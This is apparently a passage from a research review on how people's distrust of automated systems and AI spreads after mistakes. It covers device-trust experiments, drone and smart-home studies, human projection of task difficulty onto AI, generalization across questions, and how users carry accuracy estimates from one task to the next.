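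### Failed oxygen masks and a faulty fuel light

Distrust of one automated system can spread to others that do different jobs. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. About half read that an alarm sounded and the oxygen masks dropped. The pilot then explained that the automation behind the masks had failed and there was no emergency. The others read about the same flight without the failure. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation that operated the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screens in the seats, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

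In a second experiment, 120 participants imagined that the low-fuel light in a rental car came on during a long drive although the tank was almost full. They rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

In both experiments, people who read about a failure trusted the devices less overall, and the failed device lost the most trust. The evidence for this difference is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the story depended on which device people were rating. If people had treated the plane as one unit, the flaps and the video screens would have lost as much trust as the masks. The results therefore suggest a transfer ratio between 0 and 1, although Rice and colleagues describe them as a replication of system-wide trust.

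The main test of the failure's effect pooled all five devices, including the masks that had failed. A large enough drop in trust in the masks alone could have lowered the overall average and produced a difference between devices. The evidence that distrust spread comes from the averages for the other four devices, which Rice and colleagues chart but don't test separately from the masks.

The flight story also differed from its comparison in more than the failure. Readers had to picture an alarm and falling masks, and such a frightening event might lower trust in a plane even if every device had worked. Fear is less likely to be the full explanation, because the false fuel warning was merely annoying and the overall loss of trust was about as large. Rice and colleagues call the devices unrelated. They do work independently, but the same company maintains the car's fuel light and brakes, so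 a driver who finds one fault may suspect that nobody has inspected the car lately.

The researchers also tested which people generalize most. Age, gender, income and familiarity with automation did not predict the loss of trust in the working devices. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21 percent of the variation in the flight study and 18 percent in the car study. But nobody rated the devices both before and after the failure, so the researchers estimated each person's loss by comparing their rating with the average in the group that read about no failure. Someone who had never trusted cars or planes would therefore appear to have lost a lot of trust. The finding may show that people who feel worse when machines fail trust machines less in general, whether or not they generalize more from a failure.

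### Attempts to keep the components apart

If people trust several aids as one system because they can't tell which one is failing, then information about each aid should help them judge the aids separately. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested this with four simulated drones. Software on each drone labeled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gives the details. The 161 students could accept a label or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, one drone was right 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. For the rest, all four were always right. Within each group, some students learned every drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after each response, and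 others got neither.

Students who had one bad drone and no information trusted all four about equally and checked their labels about equally often. This is consistent with system-wide trust, but it may partly reflect ignorance, because a student who accepted a wrong label without looking at the photograph couldn't know that the drone had made a mistake. The informed students provide a better test, because they already knew that one drone was right 70 percent of the time and the others always. Its mistakes therefore gave them no reason to doubt the figures for the others. They rated the bad drone lower than the others, so the information helped them tell the drones apart. Yet Walliser and colleagues found that one bad drone still lowered trust in the three accurate ones, made people check labels more often and made them less accurate. This is the most convincing evidence from the drone and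 gauge experiments that people generalize when they know which component is at fault.

In 2018 Kluck and colleagues varied how the drones looked. Lopez and colleagues report that half of the participants worked with four similar drones and half with drones of different colors, sizes and wing shapes. Distrust spread in both groups, in ratings and in behavior. Lopez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed the differences but still saw each drone as just another drone. Appearance also reveals little about the software that identifies targets, so a participant might reasonably suspect that drones that look different run the same program.

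### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues gave the components separate identities instead. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house. The other half had four, each with its own name, voice and room. The assistants were of the simple kind people knew in 2022, which used a few fixed messages and did not hold conversations.

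All the rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room lights failed 40 percent of the time when the assistant controlled them, and a voice reported each failure. Students left the living room to an assistant in only about a quarter of these trials, so they heard four or five failures on average. After each part of the experiment, they rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100. The table shows these ratings and how often students used the automation, with the three working rooms averaged.

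| Measure | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use in the other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell for the living room and did not change significantly for the others. With one voice, trust in the living room fell by 26 points while trust in the working rooms rose by 19, a transfer ratio of about −0.7. The gauge studies would suggest a fall in the working rooms too. Lopez and colleagues still describe this as system-wide trust, since opinions of the working rooms changed when the living room began to fail, but distrust did not spread to them. A reliable room may have looked better beside an unreliable one, an effect that they say an earlier study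 also found.

The rise may also have had nothing to do with the failures. Students rated the automation at only about 46 after the first 12 trials, although it had made no mistakes, so 48 more trials may simply have shown them how well the working rooms performed. No group used the app without failures, so it is hard to say which design better kept distrust from spreading to other rooms. If such a group would have gained 20 points of trust in every room, with either one voice or four, then the failures lowered trust in the other rooms by almost nothing with one voice and by about 23 points with four. That would reverse the usual reading, in which separate voices keep distrust in one place. Adding a group without failures for each design would show which reading is right.

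The number of voices also did not clearly affect how much students used the automation. Averaged over both designs, they used it less in the living room and more in the other rooms after the failures began, and the difference between one voice and four was not statistically significant. There may still be a difference, because average use in the working rooms rose only in the group with one voice, and an experiment with 41 students in each group could easily have missed a real effect. The results show that people can use one faulty part less and keep using the rest, even when a single voice speaks for all of them.

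### Between people and machines on one team

The system people see may include humans as well as machines. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave 392 people in the United States and India a story about a failed oxygen-mask system on a plane. Participants rated their trust in the masks, four other devices, the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, and the airline's maintenance manager and chief executive. The failure lowered trust in both the people and the devices in both countries, and the Americans reacted more strongly. Mehta and Rice conclude that passengers treat everything and everyone involved in a flight as parts of one system.

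That conclusion may go too far. When masks drop by mistake, passengers have reason to think less of the person in charge of maintenance, and perhaps of the executive who sets the maintenance budget, but much less reason to doubt the flight attendants. Passengers who blame those responsible are tracing the fault to its cause, while passengers who also doubt the attendants are generalizing to people who had no part in it. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask how closely each person's work is connected with the masks, then compare the loss of trust in people whose work is connected with them to the loss in people whose work isn't.

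Mehta and Rice also found that people's emotions statistically explained part of the link between the failure and the lower ratings. If a bad mood lowers every rating, passengers could trust the attendants less without believing anything about how the parts of an airline are connected.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied whether distrust spreads in the opposite direction, from people to machines, in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*. In their experiment, an ultrasound technician's mistakes lowered trust in the technician but not detectably in the AI or the team. The AI made no mistakes in any version. When the technician lost sight of a vein or produced a poor image, the AI pointed out the problem and explained how to fix it, and the scan always ended successfully. The technician's mistakes therefore gave people little reason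 to trust the AI less and some reason to trust it more, so the experiment was an easy test for the idea that distrust stays with whoever made the mistake.

The researchers combined their 166 participants with 157 from an earlier experiment on an academic adviser and found the same pattern. The adviser's mistakes lowered trust in the team on two of three measures, while the technician's did so on none, but the difference between the settings was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the loss of trust was larger for the human than for the AI. A harder test would have the technician and the AI each miss a problem that the other could not have caught, and measure whether people blame either one for the other's mistake.

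These experiments suggest that distrust doesn't always spread from one member of a team to another. Airline passengers saw only the result of a fault and had to guess who caused it. In the ultrasound study, participants watched the technician make the mistake and the AI catch it. People may treat more of a team as one system when they can't see who did what.

### An assistant that runs on several models

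When a chatbot routes requests among several models, it is unusually hard for users to see which model did what. ChatGPT's voice mode, which miscounted the e's in "seventeen", runs on one model and can pass questions to another. If distrust spreads through whatever people see as one system, a user who hears the miscount should expect less of both models. A competitor's chatbot should lose little or no trust, which is what happened to the other systems in Muir and Moray's experiments. If one failure instead counts against all AI, the competitor should lose trust too. Researchers could test these predictions by measuring trust in the second model and in the competitor's chatbot, with a comparison group that heard no mistake.

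The same experiments suggest that distrust would spread widely within a single model. In them, distrust spread between the functions of one component, and a language model is a component with many functions. So even if people learned to tell apart the models behind an assistant, they might still doubt everything the failing model does.

Existing experiments can't show how well people would distinguish between the models behind a routing assistant, because participants could usually identify the faulty part. Plant operators could tell a pump from a heater, and participants in the smart home experiment were told which room had failed even when they heard only a single voice. Users of a routing assistant may have no sign of which model answered. Lee and See note that trust in the separate parts of a machine may require specific information about each part. Without it, users can track how reliable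 the assistant is for each kind of request, but not how reliable each model is.

Suppose an assistant sends 80 percent of requests to a model that is right 95 percent of the time and the rest to one that is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who can't tell them apart will learn that the assistant is right about 88 percent of the time, which is 7 points too low for the better model and 28 points too high for the weaker one. If the weaker model always gets the same kinds of requests, users can still learn which tasks the assistant does badly, even if they don't know it uses two models. If the choice of model depends on how busy the servers are, the same question may get a good answer in the morning and a bad one in the afternoon, and users' experience with that kind of question will be a poor predictor of the next answer.

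Showing the model's name beside each answer would let users track each model's performance separately. Results from the informed students in the drone experiment suggest that this would reduce the spread of distrust but not end it. Unlike people watching gauges, chatbot users can usually take their time, do the task themselves or try again, and many use the same assistant for months. If Lopez and colleagues are right about freedom and practice, both should help users judge an assistant's parts separately. Distrust should therefore spread most among new users of an assistant that hides its models, and least among experienced users who can see which model answered.

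## The view that people judge AI mistakes as they would a person's

On this view, how far people generalize from an AI's mistake depends on how hard people find the task. A teacher who sees a student get a simple sum wrong will doubt that the student can do algebra, but has little reason to doubt the student's sums after a mistake in algebra. People who reason the same way about AI will lose more confidence in it when it fails at something people find simple than when it fails at something they find difficult.

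Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI. Their experiments tested how people generalize between tasks done by a single system, but not whether a simple mistake by one company's model makes people doubt another's.

### Why an easy mistake counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux propose a model in which people think success depends on ability and difficulty. Each person or AI has one level of ability in a subject such as mathematics, and each task has one level of difficulty. More able people and systems do at least as well on every task, and none of them does better on a harder task than on an easier one. The model also assumes that a success is stronger evidence of high ability if the task was hard, and that a failure is stronger evidence of low ability if the task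 was easy. Designers of standardized tests make the same assumptions when they estimate students' ability.

Projection enters through the difficulty of a task for AI, which most people can't observe. They fall back on how hard the task is for people:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0, where people know which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, where they judge difficulty for the AI entirely by human standards.

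Suppose a user who fully projects thinks that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics, and expects these success rates:

| Question (by human standards) | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 80% |
| Medium | 90% | 50% |
| Hard | 60% | 20% |

The AI then gets an easy question wrong. A strong AI would do this 2 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the AI is strong:

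(0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.09

If it had failed a hard question instead, the probability would be (0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.33. The user's expectations for the next question follow from these probabilities:

| Next question | Before any mistake | After an easy mistake | After a hard mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 82% | 86% |
| Medium | 70% | 54% | 63% |
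| Hard | 40% | 24% | 33% |

In every row, a mistake on an easy question lowers expectations more than a mistake on a hard one. It lowers expected performance on hard questions by 16 points but on other easy questions by only 7, because even a weak AI gets most easy questions right. The transfer ratio from easy to hard questions is about 2.2, so a ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily indicate bad reasoning.

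The reasoning goes wrong if how hard people find a question is a poor guide to whether the AI will get it right. Suppose a strong AI gets 90 percent of questions right and a weak one 50 percent, however hard people find them. A user who knew this would expect 57 percent accuracy after a mistake on either an easy or a hard question. On medium questions, a user who projects human difficulty onto the AI expects 54 percent accuracy after a mistake on an easy question, which is too low, and 63 percent after a mistake on a hard one, which is too high.

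### Predictions about 414 school mathematics problems

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82 percent right, against 67 percent for the average person. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five whether people found the problem easy or hard. That version is long out of date, but it gave the researchers a case in which a problem's difficulty for people did not predict the AI's mistakes.

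In a December 2023 study, participants tried ten problems and earned money for estimating the chance that a person or ChatGPT had got each one right. One group of 222 people made predictions about a randomly chosen person, and another group of 911 made them about ChatGPT. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, predictions were about 7 points lower for a person and 3 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, where they gave it about a 90 percent chance, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they gave it about 65 percent.

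The weaker effect for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI, or that they think computers are so good at mathematics that they find even hard problems easy. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the ChatGPT predictions with those of the most optimistic tenth of people predicting a person's performance, and found that difficulty had almost the same effect in both groups. This favors the second explanation, although people who predict success on nearly every problem have little room to vary their answers.

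These predictions show that people use how hard problems are for humans to guess what an AI can do, but they don't show how people react to a failure. To test that, the researchers asked participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT or the person had solved one of the hardest problems. Participants then saw the result on a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard, and estimated again. In the researchers' regressions, failing an easy problem lowered estimates more than failing a hard one did, by about 5 points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person. Solving a hard problem raised estimates more than solving an easy one did, by about 13 points for ChatGPT and 16 for a person.

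Participants therefore judged ChatGPT's mistakes by the same rule as a person's, but applied it less strongly. The evidence is also weakest for AI failures, which matter most for this report. One reason may be that participants always predicted performance on a hard problem. Some may have thought that failing one hard problem was especially relevant to another, which would partly cancel the effect of failing an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this explanation, and an experiment in which people also predicted performance on easy problems could test it.

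The results also do not show that participants reasoned badly, since nobody had told them that human difficulty was irrelevant to ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Someone who knows little about an AI needs some initial assumption about how it will perform, and learning its success rate on each kind of task separately could take a long time. They also point out that projection can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, which might help explain why some experiments find algorithm aversion and others find a preference for algorithms.

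### Using an AI for everything or for nothing

Projection also affects which tasks people hand over to AI. Suppose people solve 78 percent of a firm's easy problems and 23 percent of its hard ones, while an AI solves 66 percent of both. The manager should give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people, but a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI won't keep to that arrangement.

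If the AI gets only the hard problems, the manager sees it succeed far more often than people do and concludes that it has more ability. The manager expects anyone with more ability to do better on easy problems too, and so gives the AI those as well. If the AI gets only the easy problems, the manager sees it do worse than people, concludes that it has less ability, and stops using it altogether.

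The AI does better than people on hard problems and worse on easy ones, so a manager who uses it for everything sees results that don't fit any single level of ability. The manager settles on the level that fits best, and keeps using the AI for everything as long as that level is above people's. A manager who never uses the AI sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection only these two extremes can last. They use an economic concept called Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which people make the best choice given their beliefs. Those beliefs are whichever ones best explain the results of that choice, even if no explanation people consider is correct. In an extension of the model where AI improves over time, people who project adopt it too late and then use it even for tasks that humans still do better.

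### Morgan and the black box

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested the prediction with the success rates in this example. Participants worked through 60 problems, 30 from each set, and gave each one to either a person or an AI. After each problem, they saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who would solve ten more problems from each set.

Half the participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The researchers described it in the active voice, as they might a person. The other half used a "black box", described in the passive voice and without any reference to humans. The researchers expected people to project less onto the less human-like AI.

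At the end, 34 percent of the 59 people who used Morgan chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15 percent of the 58 who used the black box. The best choice was to have the AI solve only the hard problems, which 55 percent of Morgan users and 73 percent of black box users chose.

These figures come from the second of two samples. In the first, which had 150 people in one group and 159 in the other, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not increase the share who made the best choice. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems people found hard. For the second sample, the researchers labeled the two sets as grade-school and high-school problems. Both samples support the claim that a less human-like presentation reduces full adoption, but the claim that it improves decisions depends on 117 people and a barely statistically significant difference (p = .046).

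Participants expected less of the black box and gave it fewer problems during the 60 rounds, so the difference in full adoption may simply reflect greater wariness. However, the difference remained when the researchers accounted for people's initial expectations. Participants' expectations across tasks are more direct evidence about generalization. People who expected Morgan to do well on one set of problems tended to expect the same on the other. This link was weaker for the black box and had disappeared by the end of the experiment, as it should if a human-like presentation makes people generalize more from one kind of task to another.

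The two versions differed in name, logo, wording and animation, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Calling something a black box may also suggest that its behavior is hard to predict. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of 2,400 people in several countries, a more human-like design made a chatbot seem more human-like but not significantly more intelligent or competent. The lower expectations of the black box may therefore have come from its label rather than from its lack of human features.

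The results also show the limits of the all-or-nothing prediction. More than half of the people who used Morgan chose the AI only for the hard problems, a pattern that should not last under full projection. Sixty results were apparently enough for most of them to notice that the AI was better at one set of problems and worse at the other.

### Equally useless answers to parents

People judge each other's mistakes by how understandable the mistakes are, as well as by how easy the task was. Suppose a parent asks a shop assistant which brand of car seat to buy. An assistant who explains where in the car to put the seat has misunderstood the question, but one who recommends a brand of baby food seems not to have listened. Neither answer helps, yet the parent will probably think less of the second assistant.

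Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people judge a chatbot's mistakes as they would a person's. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to the closest entry in a collection of answers that people have checked. When it picks the wrong entry, the parent gets a good answer to a different question. The researchers chose five pairs of conversations from about 2,200 real ones. In each pair, two parents had asked the same thing and both had received a useless answer. Other parents rated the two answers as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much less likely to make the misunderstanding behind one of them.

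In July and August 2024, 905 parents and expectant parents read three conversations with useful answers and then two with useless ones. Of these participants, 451 read the more understandable useless answers and 454 read the stranger ones. After each conversation, they estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, which showed how far they generalized. Both kinds of mistake lowered the estimates, but the drop was 80 percent larger after the stranger answers, and the drop in rated trust was 75 percent larger.

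Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49 percent of those who had seen understandable mistakes and 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second asked Dewey a question. Both differences are statistically significant, but the second is between only about 15 people and 6.

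This is stronger evidence that the kind of mistake matters than the mathematics experiment, because all the participants saw the same number of equally useless answers and some of them went on to use the chatbot. But they may have considered more than the chatbot's ability. After a near miss, a parent might think of rewording the question, but an answer about baby food gives them no idea what to try next. Someone could therefore choose the articles without believing that Dewey makes more mistakes.

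Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the stranger answers were not evidence of a worse chatbot. Dewey had picked the closest match by its own measure of similarity, and most of its answers are useful. But they studied only one chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether chatbots that make stranger mistakes also make more mistakes overall. If they do, parents would be right to treat strangeness as a warning.

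Judging a chatbot as a person can also work in its favor. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of how social chatbots recover from errors, found that some participants forgave a chatbot's mistake much as they would a person's. Of the strategies it compared, only self-correction by the chatbot fixed the error without further damaging its credibility.

### The human generalization function

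In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize across many subjects, whereas the mathematics problems and parenting questions each came from a single field. They use the term "human generalization function" for the mapping from what a person has seen a model get right or wrong to how they expect it to do on other questions.

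To measure this generalization, the researchers asked people how likely a large language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. If the estimate changed, the person had generalized from one question to the other. The survey did not name any model, so participants presumably pictured the chatbots they knew by 2024.

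The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered school and university subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of people either generalizing from one question to another or choosing not to.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs didn't change anyone's estimates. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and used more of the pairs it selected in later rounds. The collection therefore contains far more generalization than random pairs would produce, and can't be used to estimate how often people generalize in everyday use.

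BERT could predict from the text of two questions whether people would generalize between them. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a simple formula that used only whether the model being judged had answered correctly. This suggests that people generalize in fairly consistent ways that depend on what the questions are about.

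Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions to describe these patterns, with examples rather than a full map of which subjects people connect:

- A wrong answer about chemistry is very likely to change what people expect on a question about metabolism.
- A right answer about a television sitcom is unlikely to change what they expect in arithmetic.
- A right answer to a basic question about color is unlikely to affect expectations on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to.

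Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance that people would change their estimate was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the gaps between subjects arise because people expect some abilities to go together, such as mathematics and physics, but not others, such as mathematics and literature. The color example also fits human projection, because a failure on something very easy counts against the model even in another subject. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

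Vafa and colleagues also checked whether these habits work better for judging people than for judging AI. Participants saw answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Their expectations matched people's performance better than they matched the language models'. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. Since participants didn't know whom they were judging, the difference probably reflects how people and models perform rather than any attitude towards AI. But only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the comparison covered two kinds of question.

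### Why a more capable model could do worse

If people choose tasks for a model by generalizing from a few answers, a more capable model can give them more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at basic single-variable calculus. A user who tests the first model will use it only for arithmetic and get only correct answers. A user who sees the second model solve advanced problems may trust it with all mathematics. If that user asks the three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

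To find out whether real models had this problem, the researchers tested eight, from small ones such as Alpaca to GPT-4. They used BERT's predictions in place of participants to estimate how confident a person would be about a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. A model scored well if this estimated confidence was high where its answers were right and low where they were wrong.

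The researchers also varied how much mistakes mattered. When right and wrong answers counted equally, as they would for a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. For a user who wants to be 99 percent sure, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. With that weighting, GPT-4 had the lowest score of the eight models, 0.379, and Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. This is probably because GPT-4 got more of the first questions right, which made people more confident that it would correctly answer any question that seemed related, including ones it would get wrong.

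The difference is small, however. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score almost entirely measures how much people would doubt them. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62 percent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 percent. Both figures are far below 99 percent, so a user who required that much confidence would usually rely on neither model.

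The score is also an average, so it doesn't reflect that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. Its users might have been slightly more confident about each wrong answer and still have relied on fewer wrong answers in total. The study therefore shows how a more capable model could mislead people where mistakes do serious harm, but not that GPT-4 caused more harmful mistakes than weaker models did. All eight models are now obsolete, so their scores are not evidence about current ones.

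### Whether human difficulty now predicts AI errors

Human projection misleads people only if the things that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people. In 2023, how hard the 414 mathematics problems were for people did not predict ChatGPT's errors. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find a moderate link between human and AI difficulty within one kind of task, and a much less dependable link across different kinds of task.

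*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) is the closest update to the mathematics experiment. It tested models on 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, using official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students to measure how hard each problem is for people. These error rates accounted for 27 percent of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy when the models answered straight away, and 18 percent when they could reason at length first. Human difficulty was therefore a real but limited guide to the models' accuracy, and a better guide for some models than for others. Two models could have nearly the same overall score even though one failed mainly on problems students found hard and the other on problems students found easy.

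Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also found a weaker link between human difficulty and model failure with longer reasoning. They used the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict which competition problems it would fail. The correlation between these predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.45 at the highest. This measure is indirect because it uses predicted rather than actual failures. But it makes sense that once a model learns to solve the problems people find hard, its remaining mistakes will be less related to human difficulty.

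Results for other kinds of task are similar or weaker. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which used a daily newspaper word puzzle, found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between difficulty for people and the models' misses. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing code and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for models trained to reason and almost none for the others. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that people got wrong in all three attempts.

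The link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models can even reverse when different kinds of task are compared. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models produced while reasoning, so its results concern effort rather than errors. Within a type, the same puzzles tended to be hard for people and models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

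*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compared models with children on six cognitive tasks, found the opposite pattern. Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for models too, but within a task the link was weak. Each study covered only five or six kinds of task, so one or two unusual ones, such as the mazes in the puzzle study, can determine the result. Neither study can establish how human and AI difficulty compare across tasks in general.

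The clearest recent case against projecting human patterns of ability onto AI comes from vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. Yet Fable 5 was among the strongest models at reasoning and programming. Someone who saw it miscount a few shapes and judged it as they would a person would wrongly conclude that it couldn't write software.

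*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI with uneven abilities, implies that such a system's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether people can find out where it is reliable. Within a single subject, people can get some idea of where a model is reliable from how hard the questions are for humans. This helps much less across subjects, so people may learn little about a model's ability in chemistry from its mistake on a basic question about color.

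## The view that users carry one estimate from task to task

On this view, users keep a rough running estimate of how often an assistant is right and apply it to their next task, even if it is unrelated. In the strongest version, a person who ends one task thinking the assistant is right half the time will begin the next expecting the same. In a weaker version, the old estimate influences the new one but doesn't fully determine it. The evidence supports at most the weaker version.

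### An assistant with three fixed accuracies

The most detailed test is the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues. The researchers scripted a simulated assistant to answer 30 percent of grammar questions, 60 percent of travel questions and 90 percent of picture questions correctly. They chose these figures to be easy to tell apart, not to match any real model. Each of the 240 participants answered ten questions of each kind, giving 7,200 answers in all. After every question, they saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate of the assistant's accuracy.

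People whose last estimate in one task was 10 points higher than others' began the next task, on average, 3.0 points higher in the researchers' main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. If people carried a single estimate between tasks, the difference would have been 10 points. People also adjusted their estimates when they changed tasks. Those starting the picture questions, who had just come from a task the assistant did worse at, began about 6 points above their last estimate. Those starting grammar began about 3 points below theirs, though that drop could be due to chance.

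### Carry-over or a trusting personality

Some of this link could exist even if nothing carried over, because people who readily trust automation give higher estimates throughout. First estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation. Biswas and colleagues found that neither knowledge of AI nor a liking for hard thinking explained the carry-over, but they did not check whether readiness to trust automation did.

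Their main analysis allows each participant a personal baseline but assumes that these baselines are unrelated to the earlier estimates, which is wrong if some people are more trusting throughout. A stricter analysis in the paper's appendix compares participants only with themselves, to test whether a person started higher after the task that had left them with the higher estimate. A 10-point difference between a person's earlier estimates went with a difference of only 0.4 points between their next starting estimates, which is indistinguishable from zero.

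The stricter analysis probably underestimates carry-over, because each person changed tasks only twice. Someone who happens to begin the second task with an unusually high guess will probably also finish it with a high estimate, then begin the third task with a more ordinary guess. That drop between tasks hides some of the real carry-over in the analysis. The true figure could therefore lie anywhere between the results of the two analyses.

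Task order provides better evidence because the researchers randomized it, so trusting people should be about equally common among those who did travel planning after grammar and those who did it after the picture questions. The results show some carry-over. People's first estimates for a task were 0.9 points higher for every 10 points of actual accuracy in the previous task, or about 5 points higher after the picture questions than after grammar.

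The assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so it is still unclear whether its accuracy or something else about those tasks, such as how hard they felt, affected people's next estimate. Rotating the three accuracies among the tasks across participants would separate the two explanations.

### How far one answer should move an estimate

The 5 points are not directly comparable with the 60-point gap in accuracy between grammar and pictures, because people's estimates do not follow accuracy exactly. To judge how quickly people learned within a task, Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Binomial model, a standard way to apply Bayes' rule to a series of successes and failures. It treats a person's starting belief as an imagined record of earlier answers and adds each new answer to that record:

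new estimate = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) ÷ (imagined answers + observed answers)

Someone who imagines an AI getting three answers right out of four and someone who imagines it getting 75 right out of 100 both expect 75 percent accuracy. One new mistake lowers the first person's estimate a lot but barely changes the second person's.

The researchers worked out the size of each person's imagined record from two questions. Before each task, participants said what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 75 percent and says they would move to 80 after a right answer and 60 after a wrong one. An imagined record of three right answers out of four fits both replies, because a right answer would make it four out of five, or 80 percent, and a wrong one would make it three out of five, or 60 percent.

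If the assistant gets its first question wrong, the model's estimate falls from 75 percent to 3 ÷ 5, or 60 percent. A second mistake would lower it to 3 ÷ 6, or 50 percent, a smaller drop because the record is now longer. Participants' estimates moved in the direction the model predicted, but only 52 percent as far. At that rate, the estimate of the person in the example would fall about 8 points after the first mistake, to 67 percent.

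If this person updated the same way after every answer, their estimate would fall to about 58 percent after ten grammar questions with three right answers. The model's estimate would be 6 ÷ 14, or 43 percent, and the assistant's actual accuracy was 30 percent. Someone who updates slowly therefore carries less distrust into the next task, but also takes longer to correct a wrong expectation brought from another task.

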